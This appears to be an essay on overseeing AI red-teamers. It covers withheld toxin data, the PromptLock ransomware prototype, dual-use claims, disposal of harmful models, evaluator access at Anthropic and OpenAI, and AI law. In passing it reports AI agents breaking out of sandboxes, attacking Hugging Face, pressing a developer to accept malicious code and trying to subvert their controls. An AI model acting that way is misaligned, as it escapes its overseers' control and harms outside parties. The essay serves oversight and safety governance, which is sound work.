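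The withheld data may therefore be less dangerous than it looks. Restricting it was still reasonable, because IBBIS can open the files later if the risk falls but could not recall them after a public release. Unlike complete secrecy, tiered access also lets qualified scientists check the work. The team behind the 2022 drug-design experiment also withheld its chemical structures from open publication. Developers now restrict access to whole products in a similar way. NTI's *Risky Business* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have used trusted-user programmes for their biology products, GPT-Rosalind and Claude Science.

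### The ransomware from New York University

Ransomware is malicious software that locks a victim's files and demands payment. Researchers at New York University built a ransomware prototype in which a language model planned the attack and wrote new code for each run. During final testing they uploaded it to VirusTotal, a site that analyses suspicious files, without clearly marking it as academic work, according to iTnews' *Academic researchers created AI-powered "PromptLock" ransomware*.

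The security company ESET (2025) found the file there and announced the first known AI-powered ransomware on 26 August 2025. ESET said that nobody had seen the software in a real attack and that it was probably an unfinished program or a proof of concept, so iTnews overstates ESET's position when it reports that the company took it for the work of criminals. ESET added a correction on 3 September, after the researchers got in touch.

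Reports also differ about how dangerous the prototype was. iTnews describes it as non-functional outside the laboratory, while Tom's Hardware's *AI-powered PromptLocker ransomware is just an NYU research project* stresses that it could select, copy and encrypt files. The researchers' paper, *Ransomware 3.0* (2025), reports that the prototype could not spread between computers or survive on one for long. Those omissions made it less dangerous, but the paper lists them as limitations of the experiment, not as safety measures. The OECD's incident monitor classed the prototype as a hazard because it had done no harm (*NYU Researchers Develop AI-Powered Ransomware Prototype* (2025)).

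In CyberScoop's *NYU team behind AI-powered malware dubbed ‘PromptLock’*, Md Raz, who led the paper, called the upload "a stroke of luck" because it got people talking about defences. He said the team had withheld scripts and other material attackers could use. But the team had already put the program itself where a stranger could find it, and by Raz's account no major antivirus product had detected it. The publicity may well have helped defenders, but the researchers could have got it by warning antivirus companies first and announcing the work when they were ready.

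The bank's testers could avoid the same confusion by scanning their tools on private machines. If they have to use a public site, they should put a project name and contact address in the file and tell the site's operator beforehand. A criminal could copy these details, so someone at the bank must also be available to confirm that the file came from its testers.

The toxin study's release was the best planned of the three, but its precautions would be excessive for a tiny model that flatters its users. The NYU team had thought about what to withhold from publication but had not controlled the earlier test.

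### Testing the dual-use paragraph

Research is dual-use if it can help both defenders and attackers. Many AI papers include a short paragraph acknowledging this and concluding that publication will do more good than harm. Africa and Mani, who found that consistency training can increase sycophancy, acknowledge in theirs that an attacker could use the method to entrench bad behaviour. They consider the risk modest because the attacker would first have to fine-tune the model on misaligned data, which is already a hostile act, and because they believe the value to defenders "substantially outweighs the marginal offensive advantage".

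Their own models became sycophantic after training only on correct answers, which shows that bad behaviour does not always require data that looks bad. This weakens the first reason. Even when an attacker has already committed one hostile act, we need to know how much the paper would help with the next one.

The second reason may be right, but they don't measure either side. Some of their results could have helped. Consistency training raised sycophancy by an average of 19.8 percentage points in Llama models that had not been trained to follow instructions, but barely changed it (−0.2 points) in the versions that had been. This suggests an attacker would gain little from using the method on a finished chatbot. But the models' average score on a test of compliance with harmful requests rose from 0.003 to 0.113. That is a useful warning for developers, though an attacker who can fine-tune a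 model already has more direct ways to remove its refusals.

To support the claim properly, researchers would need to compare what attackers can do with and without the method. They could give two skilled teams the same model and budget, show the paper to only one, and measure how much safety training it takes to undo each team's work. They could test the paper's defensive value similarly, by checking whether auditors who have read it catch more faults than those who have not.

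Evidence of real malicious use would also help. Goldstein and Sastry recommend looking for it in companies' monitoring, journalists' investigations and incident databases. They warn that people hide malicious use, so finding none is weak evidence that there is none. As a safety margin, they also suggest treating a system that almost manages a harmful task as if it could do it, because later improvements may let it succeed.

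Requiring two competing teams for every paper on sycophancy would be too much. Africa and Mani's conclusion is plausible already, and a comparison with ordinary fine-tuning would probably be enough to support it. But when researchers make a model better at designing toxins, an unsupported claim about defensive value is not a good enough reason to release the weights.

### Disposing of a harmful model

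Before training its fraud model, the bank should decide how to get rid of it. A reasonable routine has five parts:

1. **Inventory.** List every copy, including backups, unfinished versions and files on rented computers. Fine-tuning may be stored in an adapter, a small file of changes to an existing model. Turner and colleagues caused emergent misalignment with a very small one, which would be easy to overlook.
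2. **Access list.** Name the people who may open the files, record each use, and remove people when they leave the project.
3. **Encryption.** Encrypt the weights and any training data that could be used to recreate the model, and store the keys separately.
4. **Expiry date.** Set a date on which the team will delete the model unless someone outside the team agrees to an extension.
5. **Confirmed deletion.** Have a second person check each item on the inventory, and destroy the keys so that nobody can read an encrypted copy that the search missed.

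This routine cannot prove that every copy is gone. An employee may have made an unrecorded copy, and the bank could not delete a stolen one. But it deals with the more ordinary danger that a harmful model will sit on a forgotten server for years.

Testers also have good reason to keep some of the models they build. If someone invents a better auditing tool, researchers will want to try it on models that the old tools failed to catch. Retraining a model the same way may not reproduce exactly the same fault, and other scientists may question a result they can no longer check. Researchers can also use old material to correct mistakes, as Anthropic did with stored records and reruns after its 2026 break-ins.

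The Anthropic example supports keeping logs and ordinary models more clearly than it supports keeping models built to do harm. The company's promise to preserve weights covers its publicly released models, so it doesn't settle what to do with a model like the one Anthropic trained on flawed environments in August 2026.

The toxin study's arrangement is a useful guide for specimens worth keeping. IBBIS has money to look after the material, rules for making it public if the danger falls, and a plan to pass it to another trusted organisation if IBBIS can no longer look after it. A laboratory could adopt the same terms for a deceptive model that auditors still need. The bank's fraud model probably isn't worth that expense. Once the bank has repaired the monitor and checked the repair against the fraud model, it should delete the model unless someone can name a further test that needs it.

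## Who oversees the testers

The bank's plan to delete its fraud model protects nobody unless someone can make the testers carry it out. Several people and bodies could review such a project, but they differ in what they can see and what they can stop:

| Reviewer | What it can see | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|
| The team's manager | Everything the team does, day by day | Any experiment, at once |
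| A company safety board | The reports that staff prepare for it | A project or a release, if the company has given it that power |
| A university ethics committee | The plan for studying people | University research on people, before it starts |
| A government institute | The models and documents that a developer agrees to share | Its own tests, but usually not the developer's |
| An outside evaluator | Whatever its contract allows | Nothing directly, though it may be able to publish a warning |
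| A regulator | Documents that the law lets it demand | Practices that break the rules it enforces |
| A court | Evidence that it orders the parties to produce | Unlawful conduct, usually after the harm |

The manager can act fastest but usually wants the project to succeed. A court has no stake in the result but may take years, and the two testers arrested in Iowa waited more than six for a settlement. A team that builds a dangerous model therefore needs one reviewer who can watch the work as it happens and another, outside the company, who can refuse permission.

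A safety board falls between the two. It can decide whether a project should go ahead, but it meets too rarely to notice an agent leaving its sandbox at night. It also depends on staff to tell it about projects. If the bank's testers describe their fraud model as a routine software test, the board may never discuss it.

### Why ethics committees miss this work

University ethics committees exist to protect the people who take part in research. US federal rules define a human subject as a living person whom a researcher studies by interacting with them or using private information that identifies them. The 56 models in AuditBench involved no such person, and neither would a fraud model trained on invented payments. If such a model leaked, it would hurt people outside the study.

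Even when a project has participants, the committee may review the wrong risk. Under the same rules, committees should not consider the long-range effects of applying the knowledge a study produces. If the bank paid volunteers to read the fraud model's messages, a committee would ask whether the messages might upset them, and could then approve the study without asking what a criminal could do with the training method.

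Companies build most of the strongest AI models, and few of them have an ethics committee. A company could pay a commercial review board, but the board might decide that the project needs no review because it has no human participants. University biosafety committees are a better example to follow because they examine the organism and the laboratory, whether or not anyone is taking part in a study.

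### METR's investigation of Anthropic

The four break-ins by Claude models led Anthropic to sign an agreement with METR for an unusually open independent investigation. It would run for eight weeks and could be extended if both sides agreed. Anthropic said it intended to give METR as much time as METR thought necessary. METR can read transcripts, the records of what a model wrote and did, from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's employees can share confidential information with the investigators.

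Access to both transcripts and employees matters, because a transcript may show that a model reached the internet, but only an employee can explain why nobody checked the connection. The wider set of transcripts lets METR look for incidents that the company missed. Preparing for the review was also useful, because Anthropic found the fourth break-in while assembling records for METR.

METR had published no findings from this investigation by mid-November 2026. It depends on Anthropic to supply the records and help search them. Six investigators who each read one transcript every ten minutes would get through 11,520 in eight 40-hour weeks, or about 8% of the 141,006 runs in Anthropic's first search. A run that lasted a day would probably take longer than ten minutes to read. The investigators therefore have to trust the company's search or use AI to do their own.

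METR's earlier work at OpenAI shows how hard this is. In METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three researchers describe spending six days at OpenAI to study its agents' attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI at first allowed them only two days, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). The researchers had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, even though they considered the agents "significantly worse" than human researchers in judgement and reliability.

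An evaluator can also reach a conclusion that it isn't allowed to support publicly. METR has worked under quite different terms, even at the same company. When Jurkovic and colleagues reviewed part of Anthropic's August risk report, Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the review or removed any passage from it. Anthropic did neither, though METR made minor changes in response to the company's comments.

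Anthropic redacted METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), removing most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR was free to state its main conclusions about risk and to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the missing details were commercially sensitive and might help other companies go faster. That is a plausible reason for keeping them from competitors, but readers can't tell whether the details would also embarrass Anthropic. A government body with no product to sell could read the full version and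 say publicly whether the evidence supports the conclusions.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic promised to give independent evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had started work.

The outside evaluator METR has a six-person team at Anthropic, with company computers and office space, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. The team can see roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors see, except for customer data, legally privileged documents and the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto the team's findings on risks, incidents and practices. It can demand narrow redactions, but METR can dispute them publicly without revealing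 the redacted information.

Anthropic is setting up three tiers of access for evaluators. METR has the highest, and other evaluators get less access. Those in the lowest tier study a narrow question and need the company's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, started in the lowest tier by reviewing the risk report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons. Readers of a report by an "independent evaluator" of Anthropic therefore need to know which tier the evaluator was in.

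OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations on 16 November: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the longest stay whose length has been stated, in which six people will spend four months looking for signs that models try to subvert the controls on them or their successors.

thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes Apollo's terms for publishing. Suppose an employee tells an assessor that somebody switched off a monitor for a weekend. Apollo cannot publish this unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it some other way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. OpenAI can remove confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable.

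Transluce will have six weeks to examine OpenAI's tests for faults such as deception and cheating. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains that OpenAI approves the participating staff and decides on requests for more access. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Its full findings go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which also hears disputes. At least one body with authority over the company therefore gets an uncensored account, but the public still has to trust it to act.

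Transluce writes that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, made the same complaint about the whole programme in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). She pointed out that no assessor can read the company's internal messages, and only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that they can ask to speak to people it has not approved in advance.

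On these terms OpenAI has not kept Altman's promise, although the assessors will see more than outsiders usually do. thezvi notes that none of the four assessments covers whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Apollo may notice if a model tries to escape, but no assessor is assigned to check whether a red team skipped its own approval process.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, gives a reason to expect less from any such audit. Cotra works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity. She argues that companies do not make standard safety claims that an auditor could prove or disprove, and that nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a powerful model might try to escape human control.

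This objection applies more to a model's intentions than to a tester's conduct. An auditor can check whether a sandbox has a route to the internet, whether somebody signed an approval form and whether the team deleted a model on time. Companies could open these records to inspection without waiting for a better science of AI risk.

### Testing by government institutes

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and Britain's AISI have tested Anthropic's models and safeguards under voluntary agreements. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the company gave both bodies several versions of its models, from completely unprotected to fully protected, and internal documents on known weaknesses. They could also see how strongly its filters reacted to each attack.

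The government testers found several ways past the filters. After one universal jailbreak, Anthropic redesigned the structure of its safeguards instead of blocking only that attack. The company says repeated testing over a long period uncovered more complex faults than a single evaluation could. This is Anthropic's own account of its partners, but it is more believable because it describes failures of Anthropic's own product.

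The institutes can also judge dangers that depend on secret knowledge, as the officials who tested Claude on nuclear weapons did. But under a voluntary agreement, they cannot order an AI developer to cancel an experiment. Tests run by a government body can also be unsafe. AISI had opened the network through which Mythos 5 contacted the developer and pressed them to accept malicious code. An institute that runs such tests needs its own outside reviewer.

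### What the law requires

**European Union.** The AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, including by conducting and documenting adversarial testing to find and reduce risks. It presumes that a model belongs to this group if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The Act does not set rules of engagement or specify which harmful models a tester may build.

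A voluntary code of practice adds detail, and companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply. Under the code, companies should use qualified evaluators with enough time and access, in many cases independent ones. They should also not retaliate against outside evaluators who meet certain conditions, such as leaving users' confidential data alone. These conditions address how to conduct a test, but most of the code concerns whether the test is thorough.

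California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents to the state. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is its document for this purpose, and it also covers the European code. Because the company writes the framework itself, it decides how closely the framework governs its testers.

The California Act treats some deception by a model as a reportable incident, but excludes deception in a test designed to provoke it. The exclusion is sensible, because researchers would otherwise have to report every successful experiment with a deceptive model. It also means the state may not learn about such a model while it stays in the laboratory.

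California and Illinois also have 2026 laws on auditors and audits. Such laws can specify who checks a company and how independent they must be, but they will control a red team's methods only if the auditors' standard covers them. An auditor who checks only whether a company tested its model could approve a company that ran the tests on an open network.

In September 2026 several AI companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which they promised to work with outside auditors or evaluators to check safety controls. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying that its new assessments support this commitment. A company that breaks the promise faces no legal penalty.

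The US Federal Trade Commission is conducting an inquiry into AI companies. It enforces a general ban on unfair or deceptive business practices, which could apply to a company that falsely told customers it had tested a product safely. The ban does not include a procedure for testers to follow.

In November 2026 California sued OpenAI. According to ITPro, the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said the attack on Hugging Face was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". OpenAI will be able to contest these allegations. If the case continues, the court can order the company to produce records that no evaluator has a right to see.

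A criminal case would be harder. Prosecutors in Britain and the United States have discretion, so the lawyer Ilia Kolochenko goes too far in SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’* when he says that prosecutors must begin an investigation once a victim of an AI agent files a complaint. Prosecutors would also have to prove what the people running the test knew and intended, and those people may have believed the network was closed.

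Most of these measures require tests or checks on companies but barely address what testers may do. Britain's planned authorisation of testers for child abuse imagery goes further, but nothing comparable covers a team that trains a model to steal or deceive.

### Conflicts of interest

A tester who depends on a company for income has a reason to avoid upsetting it. METR and Transluce have removed part of this problem by not taking payment for evaluations. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment for its evaluations. But AI companies give METR access to their models and free use of them, including for its research and engineering. Transluce is taking no payment for its work at OpenAI, though OpenAI covers the computing costs.

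The need for access can put the same pressure on testers as money. Transluce and OpenAI intend to hold a larger assessment in early 2027 but have not settled the details. A harsh first report could put that assessment at risk, even if nobody at OpenAI says so. The parties could reduce this risk by signing a contract for both assessments at the start and requiring OpenAI to publish its reasons if it ends one early.

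Goodfire's position is more awkward because its main readers will be OpenAI's own researchers, who will use its findings to improve their models. thezvi thinks this looks much like contract work, and mentions a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly declined. Its research may still be excellent, but the public should treat it more as help for OpenAI than as a check on it.

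The company also chooses who assesses it. OpenAI wrote in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that outside assessments protect against blind spots. But a company that chooses the assessors, the questions and the employees they may interview can easily leave its blind spots untested. It would be better for several developers to pay into a fund and let a separate body assign the evaluators.

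Employees have conflicts too, because they know the most about a project but depend on the company for their jobs. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers who had worked closely with METR on the Hugging Face investigation, ostensibly for sharing information improperly. thezvi leaves open whether the dismissals were justified, but warns that they could discourage others from talking to assessors. Anthropic's decision to let its staff share confidential information with METR is valuable for this reason.

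Competing AI developers often use the same evaluators. METR works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, so it can recognise a fault at one that it has already seen at the other. But it may not be free to warn the second company, because it learned about the fault in confidence. A shared contractor like Irregular could also cause the same accident at several developers by supplying each with the same faulty exercise.

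An evaluator with access to several companies is also a target for thieves. METR reported that in March 2026 attackers stole a key that let them run public models at its expense. In May, others probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection METR had accidentally exposed. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, and has increased its spending on security.

*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's seven principles for assessors include time to repair faults before publication. That period should have a fixed deadline, as embargoes in coordinated disclosure do.

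### A form for approving a harmful model

The bank can put the conditions for building a harmful model on a one-page form. The project leader fills it in, but other people sign most of it, so nobody approves their own work. Each person should sign only after checking the evidence, and anyone who refuses should write down why.

The form is for models that could do real damage outside the laboratory. The outside reviewer should be free to refuse, and the bank should pay the same fee either way. If the team later changes the model's training, tools or network, the signatures on lines 2, 3 and 5 expire and the work stops until those people sign again.

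| Item | What the signature confirms | Who signs |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Purpose | The project answers a stated question, and the team has tried or ruled out safer methods | A researcher from another team |
| 2. Design | The model will learn only the listed faults and skills | The same researcher |
| 3. Harm to outsiders | The estimate of what a leaked copy could do is reasonable, and the expected benefit justifies the risk | The outside reviewer |
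| 4. Permission | The owners of the original model, the data and the computers have agreed in writing, and the work is lawful | The bank's lawyer |
| 5. Containment | The signer has personally tested every route out of the sandbox and checked who can copy the weights | The head of security |
| 6. People | Nobody will be deceived without an approved plan, and testers can refuse disturbing work | A staff representative and the outside reviewer |
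| 7. Stopping rule | The form lists the results that end the work, and someone who can shut the model down is on duty during every run | The project leader and the duty officer |
| 8. Records and publication | The team will keep complete logs, and the form states who may see the findings, the data and the weights | The head of security and the lawyer |
| 9. Disposal | The form lists where copies may exist and gives a deletion date, which only the outside reviewer can extend | The project leader and the head of security |
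| 10. Permission to start | Lines 1 to 9 are complete, and the signer accepts responsibility for the project | The executive responsible for the systems, last of all |
| 11. Closure | The signer has checked that the team deleted every listed copy, or has approved a named keeper for one that auditors still need | The outside reviewer, after the project ends |
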